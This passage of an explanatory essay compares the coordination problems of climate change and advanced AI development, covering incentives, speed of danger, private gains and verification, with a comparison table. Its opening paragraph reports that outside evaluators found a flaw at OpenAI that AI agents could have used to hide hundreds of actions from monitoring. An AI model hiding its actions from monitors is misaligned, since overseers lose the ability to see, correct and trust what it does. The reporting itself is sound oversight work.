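Outside evaluators could make such sacrifices easier to verify, though thezvi writes that the companies have not yet given them the full access they promised. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked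 the fixes.

### How the two problems differ

AI developers and governments that burn fossil fuels both gain by carrying on while others hold back, but their incentives differ in several ways.

| | Climate change | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to hold back | Nearly 200 governments and billions of people | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| How quickly the danger grows | Over decades | Possibly over months |
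| What one party gains by carrying on | Cheaper energy, where clean power still costs more | A huge market, and perhaps military power |
| What one party achieves by stopping alone | Slightly less warming | Perhaps nothing, if a rival builds the same system |
| How easily others can check | Fairly easily, from fuel records and satellites | Easily for large data centres, but not for the research inside them |

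The small number of AI developers should make it easier for them to hold back. In a mathematical model, Santos and Pacheco (2011) found that small groups facing a high risk were much more likely to cooperate than large ones. Developers also have more to fear for themselves, since an executive whose AI caused human extinction would die with everyone else, while a minister who approves a coal plant may be dead before the worst of the warming.

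Cooperation is harder when a danger develops quickly. Climate negotiators have met every year for three decades and can correct a weak agreement at the next meeting. If a new generation of AI arrives every few months, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate could come too late.

The private gains are also much larger for AI. Axios estimates that about 40% of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A country can replace coal with solar panels and still have electricity, but a company that leaves the race to AGI has no substitute for what it would gain by winning.

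An AI developer that stops alone also achieves less than a country that cuts emissions alone. Each tonne of carbon dioxide the country avoids reduces warming a little, even if its neighbours do nothing, but the developer may only change which company builds the dangerous system. An AI executive could therefore care more about extinction than a climate minister cares about warming and still have less reason to act alone.

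An agreement would remove that excuse if each side could check that the other was keeping it. But inspectors who find a large data centre can't tell from outside whether the machines are answering customers' questions or designing the next model.
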